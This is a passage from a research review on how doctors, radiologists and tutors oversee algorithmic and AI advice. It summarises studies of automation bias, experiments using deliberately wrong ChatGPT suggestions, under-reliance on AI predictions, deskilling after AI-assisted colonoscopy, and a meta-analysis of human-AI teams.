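Both versions rely on records from 2010 to 2012 and on methods that are now old. The algorithm-only rule raised antibiotic use by 11.3% with a simpler method and by 7.1% with a stronger one, so a still better algorithm might do as well without the doctors. But no algorithm can use test-strip results that nobody records. If doctors began to record these results and patients' symptoms, the algorithm would have some of the information that now gives doctors an advantage, though doctors would still have to examine the patient.

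The 2019 version found that doctors in clinics with more patients per doctor were better at telling which patients were infected among those with equal predicted risk. A companion paper, *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023), estimates that doctors vary both in diagnostic skill and in how they weigh the harm of prescribing. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic from a high-risk patient may therefore have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly but worried more about resistance.

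### Patients with the same predicted risk

The comparison of treated and untreated Danish patients with equal predicted risk is a simple form of a more general test. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) developed the general test in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* and applied it to 3,617 people who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors have to decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps by turning nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

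The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
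| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

The guideline's cut-off misses about one additional serious case in 100 compared with the doctors, but it leads to fewer unnecessary stays. On these averages, the doctors seem to add little.

An average can hide useful knowledge, so the test looks at groups of patients whom an algorithm can't tell apart. The obvious way to form them is to put together patients with identical records. But even with only nine facts, 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most of them tiny. Alur and colleagues therefore use a looser definition. Let X be a patient's record and let Y be 1 if the patient has a serious outcome and 0 otherwise. A group counts as indistinguishable if

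|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group, for every algorithm f of some chosen kind. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. In other words, once the software knows which group a patient is in, none of these algorithms can say much more about the outcome. The researchers chose simple decision trees, which ask up to three questions about the record, and ended up with seven groups.

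Next they checked whether the doctors' decisions still predicted the outcome within each group. Suppose a group has 100 patients, 40 of them with serious outcomes. The doctors admit 80, including 38 of the 40, and send 20 home, including the other two. The algorithm can only give all 100 the same 40% risk. Someone who also knows the doctors' decisions can give the admitted patients a risk of 47.5% and the others 10%. This lowers the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, the usual measure of error, from 0.240 to 0.218. Alur and colleagues prove that if c is the covariance between decision and outcome, using the decision lowers this error by at least 4c², minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. In the example c is 0.06, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.014 and the actual reduction is 0.022.

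With the real patients, the doctors' decisions did predict outcomes within the groups, which shows that the doctors knew something the simple trees did not capture. The study does not show that using this knowledge improves predictions for patients as a whole. In the 724 patients set aside to measure the gain, the error was 0.144 without the doctors' decisions and 0.136 with them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

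A hospital could still gain by asking doctors only about the groups where their judgement is most informative. For each of the seven groups, it could admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies. One of them consults the doctor in a single group and automates 86% of decisions. It would admit 97.4% of serious cases, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and needlessly admit 53.6% of the other patients instead of 77.0%. For every 1,000 patients, that means roughly 135 fewer needless admissions and ten more serious cases sent home. Alur and colleagues point out that guidelines call for catching at least 99% of serious cases, so hospitals probably shouldn't use this policy. They also measured all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, so whichever policy looks best will usually do worse on new patients than its results suggest.

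It is also unclear what the doctors knew. They may have noticed that a patient looked pale and confused, or they may only have used a blood test that was in the hospital's files but not among the nine facts. A fuller algorithm could use the blood test too. The outcome depends partly on the decision, since only admitted patients can have urgent treatment in hospital. The study reduces this problem by counting patients who returned. The problem is also smaller because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment.

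### Doctors who depart from treatment guidelines

A treatment guideline is an algorithm that a doctor can apply by hand. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have a higher risk of stroke. Anticoagulants prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. A score called CHADS₂ gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. American guidelines long recommended an anticoagulant for patients with two or more points, but doctors often departed from this advice.

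*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) examined whether doctors' departures from the guideline reflected good judgement. It compared prescribing in the American health system for military veterans with estimates, from randomised trials, of how much different patients gain from the drugs. If doctors had departed from the guideline because they recognised patients who would gain unusually much or little, their choices should have matched those estimates, but they did not. The paper estimates that stricter adherence would have prevented over a fifth more strokes.

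This is stronger evidence against overrides than comparing outcomes in the records alone, because the trials measure the drug's effect. But trials can reveal differences in benefit only between patients who differ in something the trial staff recorded. A doctor may be right to withhold an anticoagulant from a man who keeps falling and hitting his head, even though his record looks like that of a patient who should have the drug.

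Depression leaves doctors more room to tailor treatment, since many drugs work about equally well on average and patients respond to them differently. In *Understanding Doctor Decision Making* (2020), Currie and MacLeod used American insurance claims to study how widely doctors varied their choice of drug. Among skilled doctors, patients did better when the doctor used a broader range of drugs, but prescribing that broke professional guidelines predicted worse results. These guidelines rule out certain choices without naming a single best drug. This suggests that doctors' judgement is useful for choosing among acceptable treatments and much less useful for going outside them. However, doctors may break the guidelines mostly for patients whom nothing else has helped, who would tend to do badly on any drug.

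### What doctors do with gene-based alerts

Hospital alert software records how doctors respond to each alert. St. Jude, a children's hospital in Memphis, began a programme in 2011 of testing patients' genes before they needed the drugs concerned. In *Clinician adherence to pharmacogenomics prescribing recommendations in clinical decision support alerts*, Nguyen, Crews and colleagues found that clinicians there followed 4,392 of 4,783 alerts, or 92%. About 80% of the alerts concerned thiopurines, a group of leukaemia drugs that can dangerously suppress the bone marrow in patients with certain gene variants. The researchers attribute the high rate to the hospital's team approach to prescribing and to clinicians' help in designing the alerts.

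Other hospitals report lower rates. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, cite a range from 19.5% to 92%. Their own study found that doctors at Sanford Health, a hospital group in the American Midwest, accepted 62.6% of 2,361 alerts about ibuprofen and similar painkillers. Some people inherit versions of the gene CYP2C9 that make them break these drugs down slowly, which can raise the risk of side effects such as stomach bleeding.

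Doctors accepted 96.1% of alerts about patients who had never been prescribed one of these drugs, but 25.1% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old. A doctor may reasonably conclude that a woman who has taken meloxicam for years without trouble can go on taking it, or may be renewing the prescription out of habit while the risk of a bleed persists. The recorded response is the same in both cases, and the study did not follow the patients to see who had a bleed.

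Accepting an alert didn't always mean following the guideline. About 86% of the alerts concerned people who break the drugs down at an intermediate rate, for whom the guideline generally suggests a lower dose. Yet doctors changed the dose in fewer than 3% of their responses. The most common response, at 43%, was the alert's default option, which removed the drug without ordering a replacement. The study also counts switching to another kind of painkiller, such as an opioid, as acceptance. Opioids have their own risks, although Massmann and colleagues think many of these patients would have received one anyway, because standard bundles of orders include both kinds of drug.

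A doctor's recorded response to an alert can even differ from what happens to the prescription. *Clinician Response to Pharmacogenetic Clinical Decision Support Alerts* (2023) covers alerts at the University of Florida's hospital, where doctors accepted 63%. The researchers could check what then happened to the drug for 392 alerts, and it matched the doctor's response in only 47%, so a hospital that relied on the recorded responses would be wrong about more than half of these cases.

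Studies of the prescriptions themselves avoid that problem. *Pharmacogenomics-Based Point-of-Care Clinical Decision Support Significantly Alters Drug Prescribing* (2017) followed 2,279 visits to eight kinds of specialist clinic, where software marked each drug green, yellow or red based on the patient's genes. Doctors responded to the severity of the warning. The odds that they would change a drug were 26 times higher for red drugs than for drugs without genetic information, and 2.4 times higher for yellow ones. Doctors who consulted the tool never prescribed a red drug. The study did not measure changes in patients' health.

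A high acceptance rate doesn't show that doctors are overseeing the software well. Suppose 90 of 100 alerts are right. A doctor who accepts all of them without reading makes 90 correct decisions. A careful doctor who overrides only the ten wrong ones makes 100. A third doctor, who overrides ten at random, rejects nine right alerts and one wrong one on average, and so makes 82 correct decisions. The careful doctor and the random one both accept 90% of alerts, while the one who never reads them accepts 100%. To tell these doctors apart, a hospital has to know which alerts were wrong.

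The time clinicians spend on an alert is a rough guide to how carefully they consider it. *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, a small study of cancer patients, reports 26 alerts and a median of seven seconds spent on each, which is enough to recognise a familiar warning but not to look through a patient's history. Clinicians accepted 31% of the alerts and dismissed 42% for the moment, keeping the prescription. Because there were so few alerts, and most concerned stomach medicines, the figures are weak evidence of how doctors handle a dangerous combination.

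### Whom teachers help

Tutoring logs can show which pupils a teacher chose to help, but not how often teachers accepted the program's suggestions. In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million actions by 339 pupils in 14 American classes that used MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program. A dashboard showed teachers each pupil's progress and suggested who might need support. After helping a pupil, the teacher could press a button to record the help.

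Teachers tended to return to the same pupils. They recorded help in 2.6% of lessons for pupils they had not helped before and in 6.8% for those they had. Some pupils need more help than others, but even after the researchers allowed for idleness, late starts and class size, earlier help raised the odds of more help by about a third. Being idle in the current lesson nearly tripled the odds of getting help, though pupils who had been idle in one lesson were slightly less likely to get help in the next.

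The researchers also interviewed nine teachers, who said they tried to spread their attention fairly. One said that pupils who had already had help twice would probably need individual attention later, outside the lesson. The logs suggest that quiet pupils can go unnoticed from one lesson to the next, which a dashboard could correct by showing teachers which pupils they haven't visited lately. The logs don't show that the teachers in the 14 classes were unfair, since going back to a struggling pupil may be the right decision.

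Pupils learned slightly more new skills in lessons where they got help, but help in one lesson did not predict more new skills in the next. A teacher's visit may get a pupil past one obstacle without changing how they approach the next topic. Teachers also choose to help pupils who are making little progress, which makes help look less effective than it is.

The study's measure of learning is also a problem. A skill counts as learned when a statistical model's estimate of the pupil's chance of a right answer first rises above 80%. The estimate combines a fixed level for each pupil, a fixed difficulty for each skill and the same small gain for every practice step. If a teacher's visit helps a pupil understand fractions, the estimate barely reflects it unless the pupil also goes on to complete more steps. The lack of a lasting gain is therefore weak evidence that teachers' help has no lasting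 effect.

The record of help is also sparse. Teachers logged help in only about 4% of the 9,565 lessons (counting each pupil's lesson separately), even though the researchers picked classes whose teachers used the button relatively often. Teachers must have left many short visits unrecorded. The log doesn't show what the teacher did, so giving a pupil the answer and asking a good question look the same.

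### Skill after routine use of AI

Checking an algorithm's work takes the same skill as working without it, and doctors may lose that skill if they seldom use it unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived.

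Before they started using the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The fall of six percentage points remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software's prompts may become less attentive without them.

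But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% found before the centres introduced it. Unless the software made doctors worse even while they were using it, that points to heavier workloads or to patients with fewer growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, and the study can't show whether the fall lasted.

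Spotting a growth on a screen is a different task from choosing a drug or deciding which pupil to help. A doctor who relies on prompts may search an image less actively, whereas one who reads a gene-based alert may learn something about the drug and remember it for the next patient. The Polish study measured how well doctors worked with the software off, which matters if it fails or isn't available, but did not test whether they had become worse at noticing the software's mistakes.

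## Experiments on how experts respond to right and wrong AI advice

Researchers measure how often experts catch an algorithm's mistakes by writing cases, or using old ones with a settled answer, and choosing what advice each expert sees. They can then give many doctors the same wrong advice and count how many follow it.

### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

The most direct test of whether doctors can oversee tailored treatment used an AI whose tailoring was worthless. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited doctors through an online survey platform and asked them to treat 60 invented patients with a drug still under development. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had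 recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. After the last patient, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

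| | First experiment (105 doctors) | Second experiment (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating of the drug for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

If the doctors in the first experiment had treated everyone, about 42 of the 60 patients would have recovered. At the rates in the table, about 34 would have recovered, and most of the eight lost recoveries would have been among patients labeled "lowly sensitive".

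Doctors who follow the label also change the evidence they see. An average doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second, because more of the first group got the drug. A doctor who compares those totals will conclude that the AI was right. Testing the label requires comparing only the treated patients in each group, and 70% of them recovered in both.

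In the second experiment, about 21 patients would recover in each group, but the average doctor would see some 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug and only eight "lowly sensitive" ones. People who often see recovery follow a treatment credit the treatment and pay too little attention to how many patients recover without it. Psychologists call this mistake an illusion of causality. In both experiments, doctors who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it higher for them. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because doctors who believed in the drug would also have given it more often.

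Sixty patients is a small sample, which partly excuses the doctors. With 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, chance alone will often make the recovery rates differ by 10 or 15 percentage points, so a doctor who began with some trust in the AI had only weak grounds for disregarding the label. The ratings of the useless drug are harder to excuse. An average doctor in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. Chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 25 points between the two groups' recovery rates, but the doctors' ratings implied gaps of 47 and 68 points.

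AI may have had little to do with these mistakes. In the first experiment, doctors with a better opinion of AI were no more likely to follow the labels. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that did not emphasise that the labels came from an AI. Neither version had a group that saw no labels, so the experiments can't show how well doctors would have judged the drug without them.

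The task also left out most of what a doctor normally uses, including medical history, examination findings and whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible when you know nothing else about the disease. The task was easier than practice in one respect, though, because the doctors saw each result immediately. A doctor who prescribes clopidogrel may wait years to learn whether a patient has another stroke.

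### Wrong suggestions mixed with right ones

An AI in use is usually right, and its overseer has to notice when it is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether doctors do this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors got the suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

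Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who saw unchanged suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who saw some wrong suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

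These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who looked at a wrong suggestion.

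The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether wrong suggestions made doctors less accurate than they would have been alone or only deprived them of correct advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 75%, for example, the correct suggestions raised scores by ten points and the mixture of right and wrong ones lowered them by less than two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice did reduce accuracy below its level without AI.

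Researchers also disagree about what to call the effect. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's public registration, treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. To show a bias towards machines, researchers would have to give some doctors the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague. In an experiment of this kind by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist.

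That result supports the objection. Whether or not the objection holds, the patient gets a wrong diagnosis when the doctor misses the error. But it matters for choosing a remedy, because a warning that AI makes mistakes will do little for doctors who accept any confident second opinion. Unlike a colleague, a faulty program can also repeat one mistake in thousands of consultations.

Experience partly protects radiologists against wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly,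 so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, though they could see the images themselves. A smaller simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training protected against wrong advice.

### Warnings, traffic lights and explanations

The 20-hour course did not prevent over-reliance in the Lahore trial, so the same group tested a remedy applied at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six invented cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions again contained deliberate errors. One group of doctors saw only the suggestions. The other first saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical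 tests, and then saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light beside each suggestion, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

Doctors with the extra signals scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or substantial. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

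A red light reminds a doctor to be careful, but it also conveys three other models' assessment of ChatGPT's advice, so some of the gain may have come from better information. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than ones they would make themselves. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green and the doctor will have one more reason to accept the wrong advice.

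Simple warnings also help, but perhaps not enough. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them on people without medical expertise, who had to decide whether invented tissue samples showed a disease. The decision depended only on which of two cell colours was more common, so participants could see the AI's errors for themselves. Telling them that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced their tendency to follow its errors more than telling them that 80% were right, although the two statements are equivalent.

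In another of their experiments, people who read a general warning before working with the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. The AI in these experiments repeatedly made the same kind of mistake on a task that people could do well alone, so it was of little use, and a warning can't change that. A school or hospital would do better not to buy such a tool.

Designers most often propose explanations as the remedy, on the theory that an expert who can read the reasoning will spot a flaw in it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's answer as either a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, or a diagnosis with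 step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The plain answer raised accuracy by five points and the ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The list seems to have misled radiologists the most. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they gave that diagnosis 63–80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. Doctors may assume a ranked list of five is complete and stop considering other diagnoses.

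However, step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists much better at rejecting errors. They gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25–31% with the plain answer. Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%). The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

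### Experts who reject good advice

Experts who distrust software make the mistake of rejecting correct advice. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 non-tutors from an online survey platform. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student well after a maths problem. Good praise names something specific the student did, preferably an effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors determined the correct answers, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

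Participants judged 20 responses without AI, 20 with a one-word verdict from GPT-4, and further sets with explanations. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right about 16 of every 20. The table shows how often people gave a wrong answer with and without the verdict.

| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Non-tutors without AI | Non-tutors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses the AI judged correctly | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
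| Responses the AI judged wrongly | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |

Non-tutors followed the AI's advice more than tutors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because it was usually right, they improved more, from 14.3 correct answers out of 20 to 14.8, while tutors went from 13.9 to 14.1. Both groups still scored below the 16 they would have got by copying the AI every time.

By these figures, a tutor overrode the AI's verdict about 4.7 times in 20 and was right in 1.4 of those, or 29%. Since that is below half, overriding the AI lowered the tutors' accuracy. Non-tutors had a similar success rate when they overrode the AI, about 31%, but they overrode it less often.

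The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they were no more accurate than the other participants, so the result doesn't show that expertise makes people worse at using AI. Their training seems to have made them confident enough to disagree with the AI but not knowledgeable enough to do it well. Senior teachers might do better, especially with their own pupils, whereas the participants here read a single sentence of praise and knew nothing about the student.

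Chen and colleagues also tested written explanations. When the tutors could read the AI's reasons, their error rate fell to 16% where the AI was right and rose to 75% where it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the average time per response rose from about six seconds to ten. Like the tutors, the radiologists did not become better at rejecting wrong answers when they could read the AI's reasons.

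The largest experiment on under-reliance compared an AI with a test that doctors already use. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 Danish general practitioners about invented patients with symptoms of a urinary infection. Each doctor estimated the probability of infection. Some then saw the result of a urine dipstick, and others saw the prediction of an AI tool that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result. All of them then estimated the probability again. The researchers gave the dipstick and the AI tool the same accuracy, with a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones.

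A dipstick result moved the doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and an AI prediction moved them by 10.9 points, or 41% less. About a third of the doctors who saw the AI barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. Doctors who ignored the AI tended to say that they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. They did not differ noticeably from the others in age or in measures of how well they prescribed, but their clinics used email and video consultations less.

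With this accuracy, a negative result should change a doctor's estimate more than a positive one. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result, which occurs in 80% of infected and 40% of uninfected patients, doubles the odds and raises the probability to 67%. A negative result, which occurs in 20% of infected and 60% of uninfected patients, cuts the odds to a third and lowers the probability to 25%. Doctors handled this difference well with the dipstick, perhaps because they learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection. With the AI, the average response would put the same patient at about 65% after a positive prediction and 35% after a negative one.

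Doctors made too little use of the AI's negative predictions. When they had planned to prescribe an antibiotic, a negative AI prediction was 38% less likely than a negative dipstick test to change their minds. In practice, this would lead to unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

Doctors would be right to respond less to the AI's prediction if it overlapped with what they already knew, but the second part of the experiment suggests that few reasoned this way. The AI drew partly on the patient's history, some of which the doctors had already read, so its prediction may have contained less that was new to them than a dipstick result would. In the second part, Huang and colleagues showed doctors both an AI prediction and a dipstick result, and told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick. These doctors changed their estimates by about as much as those who believed the two were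 separate evidence.

This is correlation neglect, the mistake that Amin and colleagues describe in theory, and it changed how often doctors prescribed. When they saw a positive AI prediction for a low-risk patient and then a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used, they prescribed almost twice as often as when they saw only the prediction. More than three-quarters of the doctors wanted to see the dipstick result separately, though fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI. Software that displays its inputs to help doctors check its reasoning may therefore lead them to count some of those inputs twice.

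### Taking part of the advice

Many treatments have several parts, so a doctor can accept AI advice on one part and not on another. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians decide how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients often need fluids through a drip, or drugs called vasopressors that raise blood pressure, and experts disagree about how much of each to give and when.

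The clinicians worked through the records of four real patients, thinking aloud. They chose treatments for the first patient without AI, and for the other three they saw recommendations from a model called the AI Clinician. Its developers designed it to learn from past patients' records which combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses led to the fewest deaths. The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendations differed from what doctors usually do.

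Clinicians' choices on both fluids and vasopressors matched the model's in 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation and in 33% when they did not. The recordings show differences among clinicians that an accept-or-reject count would miss, since it would suggest only that the model had changed about one decision in 11. Seven clinicians ignored the model throughout, and two always took at least part of its advice. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were. The other 12 weighed parts of a recommendation separately, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating.

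One clinician, for example, did not object to a small dose of a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see if they worked. Another agreed with the model's general plan and was glad to let it set the exact amount of fluid. If a log records only whether the doctor's order matches the recommendation, the first clinician's decision would be recorded as a rejection, even though the clinician might give the recommended drug two hours later. Matching orders that clinicians would have given anyway would also be recorded as acceptances.

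Nobody knows whether negotiation led to better treatment, though it looks like good oversight and the clinicians who did it found the model more useful than the others did. The model estimates the value of fluids and vasopressors in combination, so following only part of its advice may be worse than following none, as in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples. There was also no correct answer to compare the clinicians' decisions with. Critics point out that the model's advice often departs from accepted practice, and no trial had shown that following it saves lives.

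Some of the clinicians' reasons for rejecting advice were better than others. Some clinicians had a specific objection, such as to a dose of fluid so small that one compared it to "sprinkling water on her". This was a real flaw caused by the way the model grouped doses. Others rejected a recommendation because it differed from their own habits or from guidelines, but an algorithm that never differed from either would be no use to them. Explanations made clinicians rate the model as more useful but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it.

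Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside before deciding. For instance, they might raise the patient's legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart improved the circulation, which predicts whether fluids will help. Neither the model nor the clinicians had access to such a test in the study.

### From invented patients to real ones

Researchers choose how often the AI in an experiment is wrong, and that choice strongly affects how much harm they measure. Half of the suggestions were wrong in one group of the first Lahore trial, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment and 20% in the tutoring one. If each wrong suggestion lowers the score on that case by 28 points, as inferred from the Lahore figures, an AI that is wrong in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. Correct suggestions in the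 other 19 cases could easily make up for that. But a doctor who has seen 19 good suggestions in a row may look less closely at the twentieth, so each error could do more harm when errors are rare.

Participants also know they are in a study, and their mistakes harm nobody. Chen and colleagues suspect that their participants took longer when given explanations because they were trying to be accurate, and that a teacher working late at night might skip the explanation and accept the AI's advice. An overworked doctor might do the same, or dismiss the advice without reading it.

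Some evidence suggests that doctors' answers about invented patients reflect what they do in practice. Huang and colleagues linked their survey to Danish health registers and found that doctors who prescribed more antibiotics to the invented patients tended to work in clinics that prescribed more to comparable real ones. This supports using such cases to study prescribing habits, but it can't confirm how the doctors would respond to the AI tool, which did not exist.

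The most serious limit of these experiments is that they leave out private information about patients and students. An invented patient has no history beyond what the researchers wrote, so a doctor can't discover that she buys omeprazole without a prescription, and a tutor can't know that a student had never finished a problem alone. The experiments therefore include all of an expert's mistaken overrides but leave out many of the situations in which an override would be right. This makes them better at measuring whether experts notice an algorithm's errors than what experts contribute.

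Researchers could correct some of this by writing such facts into the cases. They could give the algorithm a patient's record, give the doctor the same record plus a sentence about the omeprazole, and count how many doctors override the recommendation for the right reason. They would also need cases with an irrelevant extra fact, such as that the patient seems tired, to see how many doctors override the recommendation for a bad reason.

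## Comparisons of experts alone, AI alone and the two together

An expert who rejects bad advice from an AI may also reject good advice, so a hospital that counts only one kind of mistake can't tell whether expert review helps overall. Researchers can test this by comparing experts alone, AI alone and the two together. They have run enough of these comparisons to pool the results, although few involve choosing a treatment or a teaching method.

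### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments with all three arms, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code, with different scoring systems, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

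Here M₁ is the average score of people working with AI, M₂ is the average score they are compared with, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. If people with AI average 74 points, people alone average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.4. In a test for augmentation, M₂ is the average score of people alone. In a test for synergy, it is the average score of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better in that experiment.

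The 106 experiments gave 370 such results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only the measured score mattered, letting the stronger one work alone would have been better on average.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, people with AI outperformed either alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.74 but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Using the AI therefore closed a little more than half of the gap between people and the AI.

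One set of experiments tested people on two tasks, using the same kind of display and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four points worse than the AI alone. People who had to identify birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

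Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When a person and an AI disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, more often the one with the higher accuracy. People who usually stick to their own view therefore lose little accuracy if they are the better judge, but a lot if the AI is better, unless they can pick out the cases where it is wrong.

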